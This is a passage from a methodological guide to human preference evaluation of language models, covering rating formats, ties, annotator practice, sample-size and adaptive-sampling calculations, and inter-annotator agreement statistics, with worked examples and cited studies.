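| | Naturalness | Quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.02 → 0.41 | 0.93 → 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | −0.03 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.79 |
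| RankME | 0.11 → 0.42 | 0.10 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.82 |

Separating the criteria raised agreement in eight of the nine cases. When they were separate, RankME had the highest agreement on all three criteria. For quality, separating the criteria made a bigger difference than changing the format.

The correlation between naturalness and quality also fell when the criteria were rated separately, from 0.28 to −0.04 with RankME and from 0.54 to −0.01 on the six-point scale. *RankME* presents this as evidence that workers can tell the criteria apart. But the correlation between informativeness and quality rose, from 0.55 to 0.74 with RankME, which Novikova and colleagues attribute to workers seeing the data in both the informativeness and quality tasks. The instructions for quality mentioned fluency, so its near-zero correlation with naturalness is odd. Workers who could see the data may have judged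 quality almost entirely by whether the facts were there. It is also unclear how much of the change came from separating the criteria and how much from hiding the data.

A correlation between two criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, since a careful writer may be both clearer and more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), trained raters' scores for different traits of the same essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. Correcting for real differences between the essays lowered the correlations to between 0.00 and 0.26. When the calculation also included scores from language models, the figures for the same human raters were 0.36 to 0.59, so halo estimates from different studies are hard to compare. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) found in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* that judge models' scores for one quality are also affected by other qualities.

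### What people say matters and what they reward

A designer might ask annotators what they value instead of writing weighting rules. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value with how they rate responses. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities were to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each prompt, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of several responses to it.

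People gave the highest importance to helpfulness and factuality, which averaged 90 and 89 out of 100. The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest association with the response ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher, other measured features being equal. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores 2.1 points lower.

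People who said a quality was important to them gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. When the researchers instead measured these qualities from features of the text, such as how closely a response matched the prompt, stated importance made no detectable difference on average.

So people's stated priorities are informative, but they concern qualities as people perceive them. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual. The text measure for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and nobody checked whether the responses were true, so the study can't show whether people who value facts favour correct responses. It is observational and uses models from late 2023.

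People's concrete requests were more informative about how they weighed length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Instructions should therefore address length explicitly, for example with a rule that extra detail counts only if it helps answer the question.

### Ties, "both bad", strength and reasons

Allowing ties means annotators don't have to invent a difference. Wang and colleagues didn't allow them, and told annotators who considered two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. This gives a consistent result but builds a preference for brevity into the data. If ties are allowed, though, annotators may use them to avoid hard decisions. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), annotators could call a tie only if neither response had a stable, explainable advantage on the criterion, not because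 they were unsure. They had a separate flag for problems such as truncated responses. Ties can also work in longer rankings. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language responses, annotators compared responses in pairs and then combined the results into orders such as A > C > B = D > E.

Two models can tie without being equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were ties. In a sample from one set, ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' scores made little difference. When most models can answer a question, a tie mainly reflects the question, which affects how scoring models should treat the tie.

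A "both bad" option restores some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons lack, but the label needs a narrow meaning. In *Learning When to Trust*, one button covered both wrong answers and items that annotators couldn't judge, so someone reading the data can't tell which the annotator meant.

Voters' standard for "both bad" can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and it rose even when the same voter judged the same pair. But among the decisive votes in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's expectations. A long-running project can correct for this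 by regularly collecting votes on a few fixed pairs. In the Arena data, correcting for drift estimated from other models' pairs cut the average trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

Asking how much better a response is helps separate clear preferences from doubtful ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side again in 74% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The difference is plausible, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. Annotators may also use the labels differently. Wang and colleagues hired annotators through two companies. One company's annotators mostly chose "better" for one side or the other, while the second company's ratings clustered around no preference. Training may explain this, or the second group may have had easier prompts.

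Written reasons help a project find annotators who have misunderstood the instructions. If an annotator prefers C because "it correctly explains that the Moon doesn't rotate", the problem is obvious. But reasons are poor evidence about influences that annotators don't notice, since an annotator can sincerely call a response "more informative" when it is only longer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier Nvidia project, 90% of the written reasons mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines and only 6% mentioned style, which the project took as a sign that its guidance had worked. In the PRISM data, however, length had the strongest association with people's ratings, even though their reasons closely matched the qualities they perceived and had almost no relation to length.

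### Running the sessions

Annotators can't judge accuracy without a way to check it. Wang and colleagues let theirs use a search engine but banned AI tools, which might have made the judgments for them. They also told annotators not to include fact-checking links in their written reasons. A separate field for sources would let a reviewer see what an annotator had checked. If a trustworthy reference answer exists, showing it to annotators, as *Learning When to Trust* did, saves time.

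Pay affects how much time annotators can spend. The crowd workers in *Robust Preference Alignment* earned one cent per comparison. A worker who spent two and a half minutes on each pair of 300-word responses would earn 24 cents an hour, which is a strong incentive to skim. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for sessions with a median length of about 15 minutes.

The choice between experts and crowd workers depends on what the ranking should represent. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience for programming prompts. This makes sense when the task is to apply a technical standard, though it doesn't establish how many errors experts catch. A ranking meant to represent the public needs annotators from across the public. In Petrova and colleagues' study, one Mistral model ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 5th among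 those aged 55 and over, so a narrow group of annotators would have given a different result.

Hiding model names prevents reputation from affecting the judgment. The direct evidence for this bias comes from language models rather than people. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling models that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business idea changed their assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. People probably have similar biases, and hiding names is easy. Arena reveals the names only after the vote. Responses that mention their own maker need to be edited or removed.

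Randomising the position of each model's response prevents annotators who tend to choose the left-hand response from favouring one model. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) randomly swapped the labels A and B for each item so that annotators couldn't learn which model was which. Position effects can be small in humans. Wang and colleagues found an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. Judge models can have much larger position effects.

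The instructions should also include a rule on whether formatting counts. Annotators in *From Normative Frameworks* saw raw text, with asterisks in place of bold type, and had to ignore the formatting. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to prefer a response whose formatting made it easier to read. If users will see the formatted version, annotators should see it too.

Catch items, which have an obvious right answer, identify people who aren't reading. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other irregularities. Petrova and colleagues used a language model to warn participants who typed careless messages, and removed anyone with three warnings. A catch item must have only one acceptable answer under the project's instructions. Comparing Moon responses A and D would work under any of the three weighting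 rules, but comparing B and C wouldn't work under annotator's discretion, because an attentive annotator could choose either.

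## Deciding which comparisons to collect and how many

After settling the format and instructions, the designer has to decide how many judgments to collect and on which comparisons. The simplest case is finding out which of two models annotators prefer.

### Sample size for one pair of models

Suppose annotators prefer model B to model A in 55% of comparisons. A sample of 100 judgments could easily show A ahead, because the win rate in a sample that size typically differs from the true rate by about 5 percentage points. To choose a sample size, the designer first sets the significance level and the power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference when the models are equally good. Power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

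Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

Here n is the number of independent judgments and δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Near 50%, the standard error of a win rate (its typical error) is 0.5/√n. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true win rate must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So δ must equal 2.80 × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives the formula.

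| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,905 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of judgments needed. More exact versions of the formula give slightly lower numbers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculates that 114 judgments are needed to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power.

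The formula counts only judgments that pick a winner. If 35% of votes are ties, which is common on Arena, a project has to collect about 1,200 votes to get 785 decisive ones.

Most pairs of models are easy to separate, but closely matched pairs can take hundreds of votes. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes each. The median pair was so lopsided that 26 votes would have given 90% power. In six pairs, the win rate was within 10 points of 50%, and a typical pair in that group needed 506 votes for the same power. A developer comparing a new version of a model with the last one will often be looking for a difference this small. If such a study finds no significant difference, it was probably too small, and the result doesn't show that the versions are equally good.

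Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the difference. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 judgments, and the formula gives a required sample of about 731 judgments at 90% power. But that pilot result is compatible with true win rates from about 42% to 70%, so the real requirement could be 66 judgments or many thousands. A pilot this small can reveal a large difference, but it can't reliably determine the final sample size. It is safer to choose the smallest difference worth acting on and plan the sample size to detect it.

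For a ranking of many models, simulation works better than the formula. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated comparisons among 24 transcription systems and defined power as the probability of recovering their ranking. Power reached 90% with 80 participants making 30 comparisons each, which is fewer than nine judgments for each of the 276 pairs. So few can be enough because each system's position is also estimated from its comparisons with all the others. The result depends on how far apart the systems are assumed to be.

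### Why repeated judgments count for less

Suppose five annotators judge the same two responses to the Moon prompt. If model B happened to answer that prompt badly, all five will probably vote against it, and the project will have collected five votes about a single bad answer.

If each prompt gets m judgments with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five judgments per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. Then 785 judgments give as much information as 357 independent ones, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,730 judgments. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,200 judgments when comparing two models, again assuming a correlation of 0.3.

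| Prompts | Judgments per prompt | Worth in independent judgments | Smallest win rate detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 54.0% |
| 400 | 3 | 750 | 55.1% |
| 240 | 5 | 545 | 56.0% |
| 100 | 12 | 279 | 58.4% |

With 100 prompts, even an unlimited number of annotators would never give more information than 333 independent judgments. This limit applies when the prompts represent all the prompts users might send. If a developer only wants to know which model people prefer on one fixed set of 100 prompts, adding annotators keeps improving the estimate.

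Lee found that correcting for correlation within prompts made almost no difference to the Arena results. That is because Arena's users rarely submit the same prompt twice, so the finding isn't evidence that judgments on a shared prompt are independent.

A correlation shared by all the judgments is worse. An unclear instruction, for instance, might push every annotator in the same direction. Lee calculates that a shared correlation of just 0.0001 raises the number of judgments needed to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power from 1,051 to 1,174, and that at 0.001 no number of judgments is enough.

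### Prompts, annotators or responses?

Both the arithmetic and the best experiment on the question support collecting judgments on new prompts rather than second opinions on the same ones. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three translators judged every output. Riley and colleagues then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these judgments, and measured how often a ranking was stable, meaning that every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another.

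At the same cost, one judgment per output gave more stable rankings than two judgments per output on half as many documents. Giving one translator all the systems' versions of a document also roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning outputs freely. This keeps a translator's leniency from favouring any one system.

Giving translators equal workloads made the German rankings more stable, but the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few translators did most of the work. The translators into Chinese disagreed more about single documents but agreed more about which systems were best overall, so one translator who saw many documents usually reached the same ranking as a colleague. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with training and clear guidelines to reduce disagreement on single documents.

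These annotators were experts who rated one output at a time, and leniency matters less in pairwise comparisons. Crowd workers may also make more careless mistakes than professional translators, which would make second opinions more valuable. Riley and colleagues also point out that a more stable ranking could still be further from the true one.

Collecting more than one judgment per prompt also makes sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one judgment, the most efficient number of judgments per prompt is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For example, if an expert-written prompt costs as much as four judgments and the correlation ρ is 0.3, the most efficient number is about three. A project also needs several annotators to judge some of the same items so that it can measure how much they agree.

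The remaining option is to collect more responses to each prompt. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, simulated this choice for data used to test reward models. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and treated each in turn as the true human preference. They then checked how well a second reward model's test-set accuracy predicted the harm done by optimising a language model for the second model's scores. Simulated annotators with realistic errors sorted the responses using a fixed number of pairwise comparisons.

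The results depended on how the language model used the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, where the model writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, test sets with more responses per prompt predicted the harm better, but the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. When reinforcement learning changed the language model, extra responses brought no significant benefit. So if each comparison costs the same, there is little reason to go far beyond a few responses per prompt. Larger sets are easier to justify if annotators rank each set as a whole, because they then read each response only once. Wen and colleagues used no human annotators and didn't study rankings of language models. For those rankings, extra responses to the same prompt would probably add less than new prompts.

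### Choosing comparisons as the results come in

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so collecting 785 judgments per pair would take almost 150,000 judgments. Most would go to pairs whose order was obvious after the first few dozen. Adaptive methods use the results so far to decide which comparisons to collect next.

Sorting is the first way to reduce the number of comparisons. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, sorts short lists and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the items at the top. It needs at most 69 comparisons for 20 models. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the method never compares A and C. Each comparison here is a small study that collects many human judgments of two models.

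Another approach is to collect the comparisons whose results would be most informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one response has a 99% chance of winning. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) studies which responses to compare when training a reward model. It likens a lopsided comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. It recommends pairs that are fairly even but also differ in content, so that the reward model learns about many kinds of response.

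A project that only needs to find the best model can collect fewer judgments of the others. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) first judge every model on five items, then pick the next model to judge with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. The leader therefore gets about ten times as many judgments as the model in tenth place. On 37 sets of human translation ratings from WMT, the method averaged 0.951 on a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top places, compared with 0.924 when judgments were divided equally among the models. WMT used adaptive sampling for its human evaluation in 2026. The order at the bottom is less certain with this method, though, and annotators may become stricter as the translations they see improve.

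### When to stop

An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every judgment and stops at the first significant result will find false differences far more than 5% of the time. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's winnings.

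A project can decide when to stop collecting judgments by tracking an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 coin and bets on model B before each judgment. With a moderate bet, a vote for B multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 and a vote for A by 0.6. If the models are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If B is worse, the gambler can expect to lose. Either way, the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence that B is better, however often the project checks. A second gambler bets on A in the same way, and collection stops when either has 20 coins.

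Nine votes in a row for B would be enough. Typically, it takes very roughly 36 judgments when B's true win rate is 70%, and 600 when it is 55% and the gambler bets more cautiously. Nobody needs to know the win rate beforehand, because the method adjusts the bets to the votes so far. But at a win rate of 51% it would take around 15,000 judgments, so a project also needs a maximum number of judgments, after which it reports the pair as undecided.

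### Ranking models with a fraction of the judgments

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues combine this stopping rule with sorting and a method for choosing prompts. A sorting algorithm selects two models to compare. A language model uses the available prompts and earlier results to predict which of the two annotators would prefer on each prompt. The method then draws a prompt at random, favouring those likely to produce evidence for the model that is ahead. It updates the evidence after each human judgment, and when there is enough to decide which model is better, the sorting algorithm moves on to the next pair.

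The method also allows a higher risk of error for pairs that are nearly tied or take many comparisons to settle. Putting two almost equal models in the wrong order does little harm, and being certain of their order takes the most comparisons.

They tested the method by replaying judgments from three existing datasets. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the pairwise judgments, with the share of judgments used in brackets. A random order would score 50%.

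| | LMArena, 46 models | PPE, 19 models | UltraFeedback, 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on all judgments | 62.6% (100%) | 59.8% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) |
| Quicksort, same error risk for every pair | 61.9% (15.0%) | 58.4% (29.7%) | 74.9% (11.5%) |
| Quicksort, error risk adapted to the pair | 61.0% (9.7%) | 59.3% (21.8%) | 74.7% (6.8%) |

The full method used about 7–22% of the judgments and lost little agreement, with the largest loss on LMArena. The percentages depend on how many judgments per pair the original datasets had. The method used the largest share on PPE, which had fewer than 100 judgments per pair.

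Choosing the prompts seems to have contributed little. In separate tests on single pairs, it required fewer judgments than drawing prompts at random in 57–59% of trials, where 50% would mean no advantage. Choosing the prompts with the least predictable outcomes did worse than drawing them at random, probably because a prompt on which votes split evenly gives almost no evidence about which model is better. Consistent with this, Lee's theoretical result is that if the differences between two models are spread evenly across types of prompt, no way of dividing the judgments can do much better in the worst case than drawing prompts in proportion to how common they are.

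The 5% limit on errors holds even if the language model's predictions are poor, but it depends on other assumptions. For each prompt, the probability that annotators prefer one model must stay fixed, and each judgment must be a fresh draw from that probability. These conditions fail if annotators grow stricter over time or a few people supply most of the votes. The method must also set the bet and each prompt's chance of selection before the next vote comes in, and that chance must be above zero for every prompt. If the models could be exactly equal, the threshold must rise from 20 to 40 coins.

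The guarantee for the whole ranking is that it will probably match the order the same sorting algorithm would produce with perfect knowledge of each pair. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many cycles in their data, so two sorting algorithms could give different rankings without either making an error.

### Prompts that separate models are not typical prompts

Choosing prompts because they separate models well can change which model wins, as well as how much the comparisons cost. Suppose 90% of users' prompts are everyday questions, on which annotators prefer model A 55% of the time, and 10% are programming puzzles, on which they prefer model B 80% of the time. Overall, A wins 51.5% of comparisons. But a project that used only the puzzles, because they separate the models much better, would report that B wins 80%.

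Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, prioritized the prompts on which two models' responses differed most. The top 20% of prompts produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random selection. This saves annotators' time, but a win rate from those prompts describes only the cases where the models differ most.

Weighting can correct for the selection. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts. One model wins 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, so its true win rate is 75%. If a project draws the first prompt 80% of the time, the raw win rate will be 84%. To correct this, the project weights each judgment by its prompt's true share divided by the share drawn, so a judgment on the first prompt counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and one on the second counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted win rate is 75%. The gamblers' money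 is multiplied by the same weights.

Uneven weights make the estimated win rate less precise. In this example, 100 weighted judgments give about the same precision as 64 equally weighted ones. The most efficient selection for the gamblers is much closer to even, drawing the first prompt about 58% of the time, and it would save only about a tenth of the judgments even if the project knew both win rates exactly. Weighting also requires a record of each prompt's chance of selection, and it can't correct for types of prompt that could never be selected.

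A similar bias arises when models are judged on different numbers of items. Zouhar and colleagues tried presenting the easiest items first. The adaptive method judged weak models on fewer items, so those models were judged mostly on easy ones and looked better than they were. The method's correlation with the true ranking fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal effort. Estimating each item's difficulty and correcting for it raised the correlation to 0.903.

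### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that reward models could also learn from comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes choosing between them. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Shen and colleagues found that letting their selection method include pairs of responses to different prompts made significantly better use of the judgments collected.

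When Sun and colleagues simulated 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on pairs of responses to different prompts did better at picking good responses. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were very similar, and it mostly disappeared when they were already diverse. But the annotator in these simulations was another reward model, which scores every response on one scale. A person would have to judge whether a condolence letter is better than an explanation of the Moon's rotation, and the simulations can't show whether people would do that consistently. If such comparisons were used to rank models, a model could also win because it got the easier prompt.

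## Checking whether the judgments are consistent

Before computing any scores, researchers can check the judgments for consistency in four ways. They can compare annotators with each other, ask an annotator to judge the same pairs again later, compare results from two halves of the data, and look for contradictions among one annotator's comparisons. A set of judgments can do well on one check and badly on another.

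### Agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. But two people who choose by flipping coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

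Fairly careful annotators can produce a kappa of 0.46. Suppose each annotator has an 84% chance of picking the response that most people prefer, and their misses are independent. Two annotators then agree when both pick that response or both miss it, which happens in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases.

The correction for chance depends on how a project records the choices. Suppose model X wins 80% of its comparisons with model Y. If the project numbers the two responses at random for each prompt and records "1" or "2", chance agreement is 50%, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. If it records "X" or "Y", annotators who chose X 80% of the time without reading anything would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, so the same judgments give a kappa of 0.16. Both figures are correct, but the lower one measures how well annotators agree on which prompts Y wins. Two projects can compare their kappas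 only if they recorded choices in the same way.

Ties also change the calculation. If annotators used "first", "second" and "tie" equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. When one annotator chooses a tie and the other chooses a winner, ordinary kappa treats this as just as serious a disagreement as choosing opposite winners. A weighted kappa can count it as half agreement.

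Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels by averaging agreement over all pairs of annotators. When three people choose between two responses, at least two must agree, so even a 2–1 split has one agreeing pair out of three.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

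Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It is useful when each annotator has judged only some of the pairs, which is normal in large projects. It can also give more weight to larger disagreements. One version squares the distance between two answers, so on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a disagreement between the two ends counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring points.

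For full rankings, a common measure is Kendall's W:

W = 12S / m²(n³ − n)

m is the number of annotators and n is the number of responses. Each response's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the annotators give the same order and 0 if every response has the same total.

Suppose three annotators rank the Moon responses like this:

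| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct and clear) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B (correct but full of jargon) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| C (clear but false) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| D (vague) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 20.25 = 35, and W = 12 × 35 / (9 × 60) = 0.78. Three people ranking at random would reach a W this high about one time in 20. Yet C, which contains the false claim that the Moon does not rotate, finishes second, ahead of the correct B. More than half of S comes from D, which all three annotators ranked last, so the high W hides their disagreement over the other three responses.

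W also tends to be higher when there are few annotators. With random rankings and no ties, it averages 1/m for m annotators, which is 0.33 for three people. Ties lower W, and many ties can make it hard to interpret. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, had three people and three language models rank prompts, three at a time, by how likely a real user was to have typed them. W was 0.21 for the people and 0.65 for the models. The people's ranks averaged about 1.35, when they would have averaged 2 without ties, so part of the gap may come from how often the people gave prompts tied ranks.

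### Published figures for preference data

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in 2022. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) say agreement in earlier work usually ranged from 60% to 75%, citing InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 research.

Three PhD students compared 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts for their own project, with ties allowed. Any two of them agreed on 77–80% of the pairs. This is higher than the older figures, but the pairs may have been easier to judge. The responses came from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so many of the differences in quality were probably obvious.

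Experts agree less often when they judge harder material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts on each pair. Pairwise agreement was 71.4%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. All three experts made the same choice for 57.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement was highest on the topics with the most checkable facts, law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), but was only moderate even there. It was lowest on the arts (0.35) and daily life (0.37).

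The same project treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well a model trained on these judgments could predict them, but a model could exceed it. If each expert picks the majority favourite about 83% of the time, two experts will agree only about 71% of the time, because either one may pick something else. A model that always picked the favourite would match an expert's choice about 83% of the time. In Jin and colleagues' data, all six language models used as annotators agreed with one of the students more often than the other two students did.

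Allowing ties can account for most of the disagreement between annotators. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of responses without knowing which models wrote them. Alpha was 0.47 after they excluded one annotator who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the remaining disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one response. When both preferred one response, kappa averaged 0.68.

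Their figures also show how much the choice of formula matters. For alpha, they recorded each verdict as the name of the preferred model or as a tie. With six models, that makes seven categories, which lowers chance agreement and raises alpha. They also scored each annotator against the other four using only three options, with half credit when one annotator called a tie and the other picked a model, and the average was 0.34. The kappa of 0.68 may also be partly due to how they recorded verdicts.

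Overall, agreement in 2025 and 2026 is close to what it was in 2022. Dsouza and Kovatchev's kappa of 0.40 for pairs is in the same range. The studies used different prompts, annotators and rules for ties, so a gap of a few points between two of them means little.

### Asking the same annotator again

A low kappa between two annotators could mean that they want different things, or that each of them is unsure. A repeat test helps to separate these explanations. An annotator judges the same pairs again after a delay, and the project calculates

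repeat agreement = pairs with the same choice both times / pairs repeated

In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants couldn't see their earlier answers. They preferred the same response for 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the preferred response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

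The result is about what one would see if annotators departed from their usual preference one time in five, at random, since two judgments of the same pair would then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Some of the changes were to or from the scale's middle option, "about the same", rather than reversals. The test was also small, and even if all 75 judgments were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%.

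Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the project tested its reward model only on the "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner test data, but the measured accuracy of 72.8% applies only to clear preferences. Accuracy may be lower on close calls, which were 29 of the 75 repeated pairs.

Repeating pairs in the same layout can hide position bias. An annotator who always chooses the response on the left will have perfect repeat agreement if the layout stays the same, but none if the responses are swapped. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were from 1 to 5, and saw repeated pairs with the responses in reverse order after a long delay. Some pairs contained two identical responses, which the annotators weren't told. They gave these pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgments and never scored them below 4.

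Identical pairs would also work as a consistency check in a preference project. If annotators can call a tie, a tie is the only right answer. If they can't, their choices should split evenly between left and right, and a large imbalance shows a preference for one side.

The delay matters because people who remember their first answer may repeat it without judging the pair again. The repeated pairs should also be a random sample of the project's pairs, since repeating only the easy ones would make annotators look more reliable than they are.

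### Why noisy judgments give stable averages

A ranking can be reliable even if people change a third of the choices behind it in three days. Projects rarely rely on single choices, and random errors tend to cancel when many judgments are combined.

Suppose each judgment of a response is the sum of two parts: the response's usual standing among annotators, and a random error. Let ρ be the share of the variation between judgments that comes from the first part, so that two single judgments of the same responses have a correlation of ρ. Adding up k judgments multiplies the standing by k and therefore its variance by k². The errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only k times. The reliability of the total is then k²ρ / (k²ρ + k(1 − ρ)), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

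reliability of k judgments = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Reliability of one judgment | 5 judgments | 20 judgments | 100 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

For balanced choices between two responses, ρ equals kappa. So if kappa is 0.4, the share of five annotators who prefer a response already has a reliability of 0.77.

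To check the reliability of pooled results without running the whole project again, researchers use the split-half method, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did. Because each half has only half the data, the correlation r between the two sets of scores understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 corrects for this:

split-half reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.90 between the halves, for example, becomes a reliability of 0.95.

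Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LLMAdBench* to study advertising in chatbot responses. Twelve students and researchers compared versions of a response that differed only in where an advertisement appeared: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The 258 conversations and six pairs of placements gave 1,548 comparisons. The annotators made each comparison once with the advertisement unlabelled and once with it marked as sponsored, and the project kept one judgment per comparison on each question.

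Ai and colleagues then randomly split the conversations in half 100 times and estimated the popularity of the four placements from each half. For overall preference, the corrected reliability was 0.966 without the sponsorship label and 0.975 with it.

The individual preferences behind these figures were weak. Without the label, the late placement scored 0.352, the one after the answer 0.281 and the one before the answer 0.132. In the version of the Bradley-Terry model they used, a placement's chance of winning a comparison that isn't a tie is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. So the late placement would beat the one after the answer only 56% of the time (0.352/0.633) and the one before the answer only 73% of the time. Hundreds of such judgments were enough to give nearly the same scores in both halves.

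Each of these reliabilities is a correlation between two lists of only four numbers, so the consistently low score for placing the advertisement first could keep the correlation high even if other placements sometimes changed order. Ai and colleagues also split the data by conversation, so the same twelve people contributed to both halves. The result suggests that these annotators would give similar scores on other conversations of this kind, but a project would have to put different annotators in each half to find out whether other people would too.

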